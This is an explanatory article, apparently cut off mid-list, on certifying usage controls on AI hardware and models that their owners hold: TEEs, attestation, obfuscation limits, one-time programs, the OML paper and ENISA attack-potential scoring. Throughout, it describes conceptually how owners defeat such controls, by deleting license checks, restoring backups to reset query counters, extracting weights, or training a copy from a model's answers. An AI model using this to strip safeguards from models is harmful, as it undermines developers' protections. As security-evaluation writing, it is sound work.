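# Certifying usage controls on hardware that the user owns and operates

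## What a usage control is, and why the device owner is the adversary

A usage control is a technical restriction on how, where, how often or for what purpose people may use a device or software once its supplier has handed it over. Examples include pay-television cards that decode only the channels a subscriber has paid for, chips that tie a printer to its maker's toner cartridges, and locks that tie a mobile phone to one network. Similarly, in artificial intelligence (AI), a developer may want a customer to run a model without being able to copy it, and a government may want a chip to work only in certain countries.

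In all these examples, the person the control restricts also holds the device. In a certification scheme, an independent laboratory tests a product against a published standard to determine how much resistance it offers. That resistance depends on who the adversary is, and for a usage control the adversary is the device's owner.

### How it differs from access control, licences and device security

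Access control determines who may access a resource. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, trace most of it back to the access matrix, in effect a table of which user may read or write which file. The system checks the user's right when a request arrives, but not after granting access. As *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains, an administrator therefore cannot use the access policy to govern what happens to the file afterwards.

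Usage control keeps checking permission throughout the period of use, which Park and Sandhu call continuity. They add mutability, meaning that use can change the facts that the next decision depends on. For example, buying an e-book reduces the reader's balance. Any limit on how often someone may run a program needs mutability, because the count must change with each run. Decisions in their model can depend on authorizations (attributes of the user and of the object), obligations (things someone must do before or during use) and conditions (facts about the environment). A chip that computes only under a paid licence, only while its operator files usage reports, and only inside one country would involve all three.

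Where the check runs matters more here than its logic. Traditional access control runs on a server that the provider owns. Park and Sandhu also allow for checks on the user's machine, where the provider has already delivered the content but "would like to retain some control over what the user does with the bits". Such a check needs a component that the provider can trust and the user cannot alter. Park and Sandhu do not address the design of this component, which certification schemes for owner-held devices exist largely to evaluate.

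Researchers also use "usage control" more broadly. In privacy work the roles reverse, and an individual wants to control what a company does with their personal data. *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (2023) also counts "detective" mechanisms, such as audit logs, as enforcement when no mechanism can prevent people from breaking a rule.

A licence, by contrast, is a promise. A customer who has agreed not to copy a program can still copy it, and will be held accountable only if someone finds out. A usage control is meant to make copying impossible or difficult, whatever the customer has agreed to. It usually accompanies a licence and enforces part of it, though it can also block things that the licence or the law would allow.

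Ordinary device security protects the owner from other people, often using the same parts as usage controls. For example, banks generate and check customers' PINs with a hardware security module, a small armoured computer that holds the cryptographic keys and erases them if someone opens the lid. The bank owns the module and wants it to erase the keys. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, in the textbook *Security Engineering*, lists such modules beside pay-TV cards and toner chips. The protection in a pay-TV card works against the person who has the card at home.

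### Four cases

Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *CoreLocker* (2024), applied the term "usage control" to AI models. Their concern is the moment of handover: in commercial partnerships, consulting work and software that runs on the customer's device, the developer passes the model to someone else and loses control over it. (Their "model owner" is the developer. The device owner, in the sense used here, is their "model controller".)

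The device owner mainly receives a file of weights, the numbers that are set in training and that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Anyone who holds the weights in readable form can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help. The restricting party is the developer, chip maker or state that wants to prevent some of this. Most such restrictions fall into four cases.

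- **The model on the customer's server.** A developer delivers an encrypted model to, say, a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines. The hospital may run the model but not read the weights. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* describes arrangements of this kind, which customers choose for reasons of cost, speed, sovereignty or the need to work without a network connection.
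- **The model in the phone app.** A smaller model ships inside an app and runs on the phone. The developer has the same wish as in the hospital's case, but faces a large number of owners whom it does not know, on phones that another company made.
- **The restricted AI chip.** A data-centre chip computes only while it holds a valid licence, or only in a permitted country. The restricting party may be the chip maker or a government.
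- **The open-weight model with refusals.** Anyone may download the weights. Before publishing them, the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, for instance for help with making weapons.

The cases differ in what the owner must not do. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999), a study of threats to smart cards, separates data that the cardholder may not know from data that the cardholder may know but not change. The first kind includes the secret in a building pass, since anyone who learns it can make more passes. The second includes the balance on a stored-value card, since a holder who can change it can create money. The server and the phone app need secrecy, and a leak cannot be undone, because copies of the weights can circulate forever. The restricted chip needs integrity, so the owner may know how the licence check works, provided that the check stays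 in place. The open-weight developer also wants integrity, but the owner already has all the weights, and the restriction exists only in their values.

### Keys, protected processors and attestation

Encryption makes the weights unreadable to anyone without the key, a secret number. This protects the model in transit and on disk. But the machine must decrypt the weights to use them, so Microsoft distinguishes theft of stored files and keys from theft while a running program holds them decrypted. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, and the owner controls the operating system, so the owner can read the decrypted weights.

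A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are two well-known designs. With a TEE on the hospital's server, the key and the decrypted weights can stay inside the shielded part while questions go in and answers come out. If the model runs on a separate accelerator chip, the shielding also has to cover that chip and the path to it.

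The developer still has to know, from a distance, that they are communicating with a genuine TEE and not a program imitating one. Remote attestation lets them check this by having the device send a signed statement about which hardware and code it is running, which someone elsewhere verifies. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester, which is the device, measures its own software, in practice by taking short digital fingerprints of the code, and signs the measurements. The verifier compares them with the values it expects, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In one of the document's examples, which closely resembles the hospital's server, a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from attackers, "potentially the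 customer themselves", so its service releases the model or the decryption key only after a successful attestation.

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the signing key and the circuitry behind it. In the start-up sequence that Birkholz and colleagues use as an illustration, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts next, and that program measures the core of the operating system before handing over to it. Nothing measures the bottom layer of this sequence, so somebody outside the device, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. This layer is the root of trust. It consists of the key and circuitry, usually set at manufacture, on which all the device's later security claims depend. An owner who extracted the key could sign false statements about what code the device was running.

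Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. Attestation informs the choice by reporting what a device runs. The signature on that report cannot show how well the device would withstand drilling, probing or prolonged attack, which is part of its trustworthiness.

### The intruder, the thief and the owner

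Most computer security assumes that the person operating the machine is on the defender's side. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, use the term "man-at-the-end" for situations where that person may be the attacker, by analogy with the "man in the middle" who intercepts messages in transit. Collberg, in *Engineering Code Obfuscation* (2016), gives the example of a household that tampers with its electricity meter to avoid paying. The term also covers thieves, since *CheckMATE '24* (2024), a workshop on such attacks, lists a stolen smartphone as a typical target, along with software for paid TV channels. An owner, however, has advantages that a thief lacks.

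| | Remote intruder | Thief | Device owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Until someone notices and closes the way in | Long, but the victim can report the loss and the issuer can cancel the device | No limit |
| Physical access | None | Full, but to a device that someone else set up | Full, including the power supply, the network and the room |
| Samples | Possibly many machines, none to take apart | Usually one | As many as the owner can buy |
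| Legal standing | Unlawful entry | Unlawful possession | Lawful possession; the law on tampering varies |
| Typical motive | Data, money, sabotage | Resale, stored data | Avoiding fees, lifting a restriction, selling copies |

According to Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996), the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. If not, simple measures may be enough. Banks at the time kept their security modules under observation in a computer room and controlled service engineers' visits, so it mattered little that an engineer with repeated access could have defeated a module. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) calls guards, cameras and badge readers environmental security and treats them as a complement to the device's own protection. When the owner is the adversary, environmental security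 is absent or serves the adversary. The guards at the hospital's data centre, for example, work for the hospital. The owner can also unplug the network cable, and Microsoft points out that a device without a connection cannot rely on live monitoring, new policies or revocation (the withdrawal of trust from a compromised key or device).

Having several samples helps an attacker, who can learn by breaking them. Schneier and Shostack observe that a cardholder can take cards into a laboratory and destroy them to find out how they work. A thief with one stolen phone gets one chance, while an owner can ruin several devices and use what they learn to attack one that still works. If the same attack works on every device of that kind, it is a class break. When many devices share a secret, an attacker needs to extract it from only one of them. Most owners will never try, but the designer of the phone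 app has to plan for the most determined user.

The law restrains an owner less than it restrains a thief. *Man-At-The-End attacks* (2015) describes this attacker as having "limitless and authorized access to the target", and "authorized" matters as much as "limitless" because the attacker doesn't have to break in. Anderson's chapter notes that in the contest over toner cartridges, the printer makers and the independent firms trying to enter their market were both acting lawfully; whether unlocking a phone is a crime depends on the method and the country. The motives are ordinary too, and an owner who feels entitled to full use of something they paid for may not regard bypassing its controls as an attack.

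In 1991, engineers at IBM proposed sorting attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. A device owner can belong to any of these groups. A phone user may be a clever outsider, while the operator of a thousand restricted AI chips is more likely to be a funded organisation, perhaps backed by a state. According to Anderson's chapter, the boundaries between these groups have blurred because people of modest means can rent time on expensive laboratory equipment. Evaluators combine time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment into a points score called attack potential.

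The restricting party often knows who the owner is, and a hospital or data-centre operator has contracts, a reputation and future deliveries to lose. The restricting party therefore has some leverage in the server and chip cases, but little over the users of a phone app and almost none over someone who has downloaded an open-weight model anonymously.

### Tamper resistance, evidence and response

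Weingart distinguishes three ways of protecting a device against physical interference. Tamper resistance makes interference hard, as the steel of a bank vault does. Tamper evidence makes it visible afterwards, for instance with a seal that cannot be replaced unnoticed or a paint that changes colour when scratched. Tamper response makes the device react, as a burglar alarm does. Where no guard is near enough to answer an alarm, the device may erase its secret data.

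Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the device for traces of tampering, as Weingart points out. A bank can inspect its own modules, but a developer whose model is on a hospital's server needs a contractual right to send someone to inspect it. The developer of a phone app has no realistic way to inspect its customers' phones.

Tamper response works without an inspector's visit, which makes it attractive against an owner, but it can misfire. Anderson's chapter gives the example of a module that destroys its secrets when frozen and so cannot travel safely by air, because aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C. With a restricted AI chip, a false alarm could disable an expensive machine whose owner had done nothing wrong. The open-weight model has no casing to seal and no keys to erase, so the physical versions of all three do not apply to it.

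### Who takes part in certification

Besides the restricting party and the device owner, three other parties are involved. The manufacturer builds the device and usually installs its root of trust. An evaluation laboratory examines the product and tries to defeat its protections. A certification body oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, the US government licenses the laboratories.

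One organisation can fill several of these roles. A chip maker that restricts its own chips is both the manufacturer and the restricting party. The developer in the hospital's case is only the restricting party, and depends on a root of trust that a processor company created. Schneier and Shostack found at least five or six parties in most smart-card systems. They remarked that analysts like to treat the issuer, the manufacturer and the software engineers as one party, although they rarely are.

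A bank that buys a certified security module reads the certificate to learn how well the module will protect the bank. With a usage control, the party imposing the restriction needs that assurance instead, and the laboratory has to imitate attacks by the customer who buys the device.

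## What software alone can and cannot enforce on an owner's machine

A developer who wants to restrict a model on a customer's machine can write the restriction into the program, as a few lines of code that check for permission before the model answers. This costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware. It also gives little protection against an owner who is willing to take the program apart, because of three facts about any ordinary computer without a shielded part:

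1. **The owner can read memory.** The operating system gives the owner access to any key that a check uses, as well as to decrypted weights, and lets the owner watch the check run.
2. **The owner can copy state.** Whatever a program records between runs, such as a count or an expiry date, is data in memory or on disk. The owner can save it and put it back later.
3. **The owner can alter code.** A check consists of instructions, which the owner can change or skip.

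An owner can observe a software check, roll back its records or remove it. Removal takes some skill, because the owner has to find the check and cut it out without damaging the model. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes the case where removal is easiest, a model that answers only if the developer's digital signature accompanies the question. Nobody can forge the signature without the developer's secret key, but the owner can simply find the line of code that tests the signature and delete it.

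Developers try to make usage controls harder to remove through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Obfuscation does not prevent copying, since an owner can copy a program without understanding it.

### A licence for 1,000 queries

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a hospital for 1,000 queries, and the program records the number used in a file. The hospital's administrator backs up the file before the first query. After the thousandth, the program stops answering. The administrator then restores the backup, which resets the count to zero and gives the hospital another 1,000 queries. The administrator can repeat this each time the hospital reaches the limit.

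Encrypting the file that stores the run count doesn't stop an administrator from resetting the count, because the administrator can restore an older encrypted copy without reading it. Signing the file doesn't help either, since the old signature is still valid. If the developer hides the count elsewhere on the disk, the administrator can restore the whole disk. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) explain in *One-Time Programs* that software alone cannot limit the number of runs, because anyone can copy it and run it again.

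A hardware counter keeps the number in a circuit that only counts upwards, so restoring a backup cannot reset it. Many phones already contain something similar. *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes the "counter lockbox", found for example in Apple's Secure Enclave Processor. The lockbox protects an encryption key with a password, counts wrong guesses and deletes the key once they exceed a limit.

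A hardware counter that only reports a number is easy to bypass, because the administrator can alter the program to ignore it. The hardware has to withhold something the program needs, such as the key to the encrypted weights. Even then, the first query would put the decrypted weights into ordinary memory, where the administrator could copy them and then run the model without the counter. For the limit to hold, either the model must also run inside shielded hardware, or each key the hardware releases must work for only one input.

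An online server keeps the count on a machine that the developer owns. If the server only grants permission and the whole model is at the hospital, the administrator can delete the request for permission. If the server performs a part of the computation that the hospital cannot reproduce, the hospital needs the server for every answer, and the developer can stop providing that part after 1,000 answers. Cheng (2025), in *OML*, a set of slides on the same project, calls this part the "critical compute". It should be small, so that most of the computation runs on the customer's machine. The model stops working whenever the connection fails.

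### What obfuscation can hide

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; the full version of a 2001 paper) defines the strongest form of obfuscation, the "virtual black box", and proves that no method achieves it for all programs. Someone who holds the code of a program obfuscated this way can learn nothing more than someone who can only send the program inputs and read its outputs.

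Formally, an obfuscator O turns a circuit C, a program with inputs of a fixed length, into a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. For every efficient attacker A, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query C, such that

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S with query access to C outputs 1]| ≤ ε(|C|),

where ε shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the circuit grows. The attacker outputs a single bit, such as a guess at whether the program has some property. This makes the requirement weak, and a proof that nobody can meet it correspondingly strong.

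The proof uses two secret random k-bit strings, a and b. Program C returns b when its input is a, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has code for both, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get 1. Someone who can only send queries has no code to feed in and would have to guess a secret string, and the chance of guessing correctly falls exponentially with k. The code therefore always reveals something that queries do not, which is that C is this program rather than one that returns only zeros. Barak and colleagues then merge C and D into a single program and, with more work, extend the result to circuits.

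"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" uses a counterexample it calls "somewhat contrived" to rule out an obfuscator that works for every program. This does not show that a particular AI model is impossible to obfuscate. Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs does not avoid the problem, because under widely believed assumptions the counterexample still works for a very limited class of circuits. A developer would need a security argument for the specific model.

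The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient attacker can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. This does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, because if every program for a function reveals the secret, the obfuscated one will too. But Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides the differences between two programs as well as any other method, provided that the developer first pads each program to the size of the other method's output. The padded program and that output then have the same size and function, so an efficient attacker cannot tell them apart once both are obfuscated. Obfuscating the padded program therefore reveals nothing that the other method hides.

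*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator. The constructions from well-founded assumptions are not secure against quantum computers, according to *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025). It is still an open question whether any version is secure against them. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that many of the assumptions behind the current lattice-based candidates are known to be false.

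Speed is the more immediate obstacle. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one major bottleneck, but its June 2026 revision still describes the technique as "far from practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a team building such an obfuscator, set a third-quarter 2026 target of handling programs with at least 64 bits of input. That is about eight characters of text, while a question to a language model can be thousands of words long.

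### Programs that run only once

Even perfect obfuscation would not enforce the 1,000-query licence, because the administrator could restore the program from a backup without understanding it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore defined the one-time program, which a user can run on one input of their choice and which reveals nothing beyond the result. A k-time program allows k runs, so enforcing the hospital's licence would require a 1,000-time program.

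A one-time program combines software with a simple device, the one-time memory. The software is a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of the program in which each input bit has one key for 0 and another for 1. Each one-time memory stores the two keys for one bit. When the user supplies a 0 or a 1, the device sets a tamper-proof bit, releases the corresponding key and never reads the other. With only one key for each bit, the user can run the program on exactly one input. Copying the software does not let the user run it on a different input, because the user cannot obtain the remaining keys.

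This still depends on a very small amount of hardware. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that memory the device never reads does not leak, and that the owner cannot reset the single bit. A shielded processor with a counter would also work, but it uses its secret key at every step, and a leak of that key would undo all the protection.

One-time memories never became a standard part of phones or computers. Eldridge and colleagues showed that counter lockboxes can replace them, using a constant number of lockboxes per bit of input, and judged the method potentially practical for small to modest inputs. Applying it to a large model is much harder. A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, so a licence for 1,000 runs would need 1,000 separately garbled copies of the model.

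Quantum physics offers another way to prevent copying. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a signing key stored as a quantum state, which nobody can duplicate and which signing destroys. The signer needs a quantum computer, and the scheme needs obfuscation to be secure, which the paper's implementation omits because it would have required too much computation.

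### Extraction and forgery in the OML paper

OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", and describes a model that anyone can download and run but that is meant to give good answers only when the developer permits the query. According to Cheng's slides, the work began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up, so it has a commercial purpose. Its definitions are still useful because they separate two ways a lock can fail.

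For an input x, the user sends the developer a value derived from x and receives a permission token made with the developer's secret key. The attacker can inspect and alter the whole locked model and may make N permitted queries. The two security requirements take the form of games:

- **Extraction resistance.** The attacker produces a separate model that needs no tokens. The attacker wins if, on a fresh random input, its answer is within a set distance of the original model's answer.
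- **Permission-forgery resistance.** The attacker receives a fresh input and must produce a token for it. The attacker wins if the locked model, given that token, answers within the same distance of the original.

A scheme meets either requirement, for a given running time t and number of queries N, if no attacker within those limits wins with more than a stated probability. The simple signature check meets the forgery requirement but fails the extraction requirement completely, because the owner can delete the check.

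Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, such an attacker can query every input and store the answers in a table.

They also claim that indistinguishability obfuscation, together with unforgeable signatures, would provide resistance to both forgery and extraction. The forgery argument is straightforward, since a working token must contain a valid signature. The extraction argument compares the simple signature check with a second circuit that computes the same function, but in which nobody can separate the check from the model. Obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable, but the argument has a gap because it assumes that the second circuit exists.

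### Why encrypted computation needs a key holder elsewhere

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could encrypt the model's weights this way, and the hospital could run the model without ever having the weights in readable form. This protection rests on well-studied mathematical problems, unlike a lock based on obscure code.

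But the answer is encrypted too, under the same key as the weights. If the hospital had the key to read the answers, it could also decrypt the model, so someone else must hold the key and decrypt each answer. In the OML design, the developer does this, and only for permitted queries. The key holder must also check that the hospital has submitted a real answer, because an encrypted weight would look the same. The hospital therefore still depends on an outside server, or on a shielded chip that holds the key. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the extra computation is often 1,000 to 100,000 times that of running the model normally, and they consider the method infeasible for full-scale language models.

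### Copying a model through its answers

Even an unbreakable runtime lock has to let permitted answers out. The owner can collect those answers, along with the questions, and train another model to give similar ones. No such lock can prevent this, because the training happens elsewhere, on data the owner legitimately received. Virtual black-box obfuscation would not help either, since it hides only what an attacker could not learn from queries.

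Cheng and colleagues use learning theory to estimate how many answers are enough. If the attacker trains on N randomly drawn questions and finds the best-fitting model in a class that includes the original, the expected squared error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here C is a constant and d, the pseudo-dimension, measures the variety of functions the class can represent. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a developer must keep N below a threshold of this form. That is necessary against this attacker, but a smaller quota is not necessarily safe, because the formula gives a number of answers that is enough for copying, not the minimum. An attacker who chooses questions carefully, starts from another trained model or wants only one narrow skill may need far fewer.

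A reliable query counter still helps, because it limits the hospital to 1,000 training examples. The copy would also be only an approximation of the original, and might do badly on questions unlike those the hospital asked. Beyond that, the developer depends on a licence term that forbids such training and on finding out when someone breaks it.

### When raising the cost is enough

One objection is that a software control does not have to be unbreakable. It only has to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and ordinary obfuscation does this immediately, with almost no effect on speed. Cheng's slides accept that obfuscation "raises the bar" but call relying on it dangerous for high-value models.

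The objection holds if every owner has to repeat the work, but usually one person can remove the check and publish the altered program for everyone else to use with almost no effort. The developer therefore has to compare the effort needed for the first successful attack with its value to everyone who might benefit. Obfuscation may be enough for a phone app whose developer replaces a cheap model every few weeks, since it only has to delay attackers until the next replacement. It is a poor choice for the hospital's model if the weights were expensive to train and will stay valuable for years.

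OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, is meant to deter licence violations rather than prevent them. The developer trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model and uses them to test public services for unlicensed use. By their formula, if a company fails to report 10% of its queries, 50 independent tests would have about a 99.5% chance of exposing it, and it would then lose a deposit. The tests cannot detect someone who runs the model privately.

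## Attack potential, the score for resistance to tampering

Moving a key or a counter from software into hardware makes an attack harder, though never impossible. Certification laboratories measure the difficulty with the attack-potential score. The laboratory looks for the easiest attack that would work on the product and adds up points for the effort that attack requires. A higher total means the product is more resistant.

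The score comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, and its accompanying manual for laboratories, which covers every kind of product. European certification authorities, with advice from the smart-card industry, adapted the manual's scoring to chips in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, based its own *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) on that text. ENISA's version governs evaluations under the EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria certification scheme.

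ENISA's version 2, dated February 2025, carried a notice that it was not yet legally binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it binding for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025. Slides from May 2026 by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, show the same result bands. Beyond smart cards, OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, part of a specification for open-source root-of-trust firmware, uses the scale to define the attacker.

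### Finding an attack and repeating it

An attack earns points in two phases, identification and exploitation. Identification is finding the attack and showing that it works, including building any equipment. It ends with a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is repeating the attack on another copy of the product by following the script. The laboratory assumes that a different person does this. It adds the points from both phases.

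Unlike the general Common Criteria manual, ENISA separates the phases, because people who rely on smart-card certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes "once a script is published on the Internet". The same applies to a usage control, since one skilled owner can publish an attack for others to repeat. ENISA calls full sharing of the script a worst case, since competing criminal groups may keep their methods secret.

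The laboratory does not have to carry out the whole attack. If an experiment reveals part of a key, the evaluators must explain how an attacker would obtain the rest, but they can skip experiments whose outcome is clear. They often estimate the exploitation phase instead of performing it.

### The six factors

The table gives the points for each factor, with identification before the slash and exploitation after it.

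| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 2/2; sensitive (certain teams only) 4/3; critical (strict need-to-know) 6/5; critical+ (a few individuals) 9/not practical |
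| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

**Elapsed time** earns more points in exploitation because every later attacker has to spend that time again. The top step, over four months, is an exception, and the laboratory must justify it with measurements it can extrapolate from.

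**Expertise** depends on what the attacker can do without help. A proficient person can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can adapt a method to a new target or invent one. Someone who can operate a tool that nobody could learn from its manual alone also counts as an expert. The highest level requires experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and the physical modification of chips.

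**Knowledge of the product** measures how closely the manufacturer guards the design information that the attacker needs. Exploitation rarely earns points for secret knowledge, because later attackers get what the first attacker learned from the script. An open-source design earns almost no points for this factor. OpenPRoT treats knowledge of its design as public and only the signing keys as critical.

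**Access to samples** counts how many devices the attacker must destroy, try out or compare. ENISA asks evaluators to consider what samples cost, but the points depend only on the number, so an attack on fewer than ten expensive servers earns no points. ENISA also sets limits on the number of samples, above which an attack is "not practical". If a manufacturer expects to build n products, the limit for identification is the lower of 2,000 samples and n / (1 + (log n)²). For exploitation, it is the lower of 500 samples and n / (1 + (log n)³). With 20,000 products, the limits are 1,025 and 248 samples.

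Any "not practical" entry gives the product the highest rating, whatever the other factors are. That is reasonable for bank cards, which an attacker would have to collect one by one. It is less reasonable for restricted AI chips, because a data-centre operator might own several thousand of those 20,000 and be willing to ruin 248 of them to unlock the rest.

**Equipment** depends mainly on the purchase price, new or refurbished:

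- **Standard:** up to €10,000. Examples are a computer, a low-end oscilloscope and a workstation for disturbing a chip's power supply.
- **Specialised:** between €10,000 and €200,000. Examples are a high-end laser workstation and a station for placing microscopic probes on a chip.
- **Bespoke:** over €200,000. An example is a high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and add wiring inside a chip.

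These prices are for single tools and do not show what an attack costs. If an attacker can rent a bespoke tool, the evaluators may reconsider its class. Conversely, two clearly different sets of specialised equipment together count as bespoke.

**Open samples** are units that the manufacturer supplies for the evaluation with some protections switched off or with the ability to run test software. Samples with known secrets contain a key or PIN that the evaluators know in advance. Both make testing faster. A real attacker might obtain such units by theft or with an insider's help, so the points assigned to them depend on how well the manufacturer guards them. The laboratory scores the attack both with and without the samples, and normally uses the lower total. If the attack would be impractical without them, the laboratory uses that result instead, provided that the samples are not publicly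 available and the manufacturer formally declares that users cannot reach the same function on an ordinary device.

### From points to assurance levels

The total places the product in one of five bands. The Common Criteria set the required resistance through vulnerability-analysis levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A product passes a level only if no workable attack on it scores below the corresponding band.

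| Total points | Product resists attackers with a potential of | Highest level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to Basic attackers, but the laboratory searches for vulnerabilities more thoroughly at AVA_VAN.2. The top two levels, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, differ in how capable an attacker the product must resist. *Scheme note 11* (2013), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, points out that the standard then described these two levels identically except for the attack potential. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, likewise pairs AVA_VAN.4 with Moderate and AVA_VAN.5 with High.

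Each band is named after the attacker the product can withstand. A product whose easiest attack scores 18 withstands a Basic attacker, but an Enhanced-Basic attacker can break it. It can therefore pass AVA_VAN.2 even though the laboratory knows of a working attack. Guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, requires evaluators to report such residual vulnerabilities only if they are in the next category up. For AVA_VAN.2, evaluators must report attacks that need Enhanced-Basic potential but can omit harder ones.

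The laboratory has far less time than an owner. ENISA expects AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, after the evaluators finish their analysis on paper. Testing a product built on an already certified chip takes one to three person-months. An evaluator who cannot finish an attack in that time may extrapolate from partial results, which open samples make easier. Evaluators must at least consider a list of known attack types, including physical modification, disturbing the chip while it computes, and measuring its power consumption or radiation. ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new types, but an attack that nobody thinks of during those months does not affect the score.

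### A hypothetical AI device

The following example is illustrative, since ENISA did not write this scoring table or its companion for larger devices with AI hardware in mind. Suppose each accelerator card holds its own secret key, which decrypts a licensed model. An expert with equipment costing less than €10,000 needs more than a month to find a way to extract the key. A proficient person with similar equipment can then follow the expert's script and extract the key from another card in less than a day. The design information is public, and the attack uses fewer than ten cards.

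A second card is sealed more carefully. Finding an attack takes experts in several fields more than a month, and they need a high-end focused ion beam. Repeating the attack still takes an expert several weeks with the same machine.

| Factor | Simple card: finding | Simple card: repeating | Sealed card: finding | Sealed card: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
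| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Open samples | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| **Sum** | **11** | **7** | **17** | **16** |

The simple card scores 18, which is Basic, and the sealed card scores 33, which is High.

Suppose the manufacturer put the same master key in every card. ENISA then generally gives no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key and nobody has to attack a second card. The simple card falls to 11 points, too few for any rating, so it fails even AVA_VAN.1. The sealed card falls from 33 points to 17, or from High to Basic.

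A manufacturer cannot easily make up for a shared key with stronger protection. Time, expertise and equipment can contribute at most 6 + 7 + 7 = 20 points to identification if the design is public and the attack needs fewer than ten samples, and 20 points is still Basic. Further points would have to come mainly from keeping design information secret or from forcing the attacker to use up many samples. It is simpler to give each device its own key.

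Separate keys help less when the secret is the model's weights. Every card decrypts the same weights, so an owner who extracts them from one card can publish them, and later users need neither a card nor a script. ENISA's document does not discuss AI models, but the reasoning behind the master-key rule would apply equally to the weights. On that reading, the simple card again scores 11 and the sealed card 17, even with separate keys.

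With restricted chips, however, an owner has to repeat the attack on each chip if the licence check runs separately on every one and each has its own key. The exploitation points then represent work that an operator with a thousand chips would have to do a thousand times.

### Devices with security boxes

An AI server is much larger than a smart card and has a case, circuit boards, cables and several chips, so it more closely resembles the products covered by ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). These include payment terminals, hardware security modules and the recording units of tachographs, which log lorry drivers' driving time. The Commission made version 2 of this document binding at the same time as the smart-card document. The Commission lists the protection profile for TEEs, a standard set of security requirements for them, outside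 both groups.

The equipment points are the same, but several other parts of the calculation differ:

- **Time:** a day means eight hours of work and a week means forty. If a machine runs unattended, the evaluators divide the elapsed time by three.
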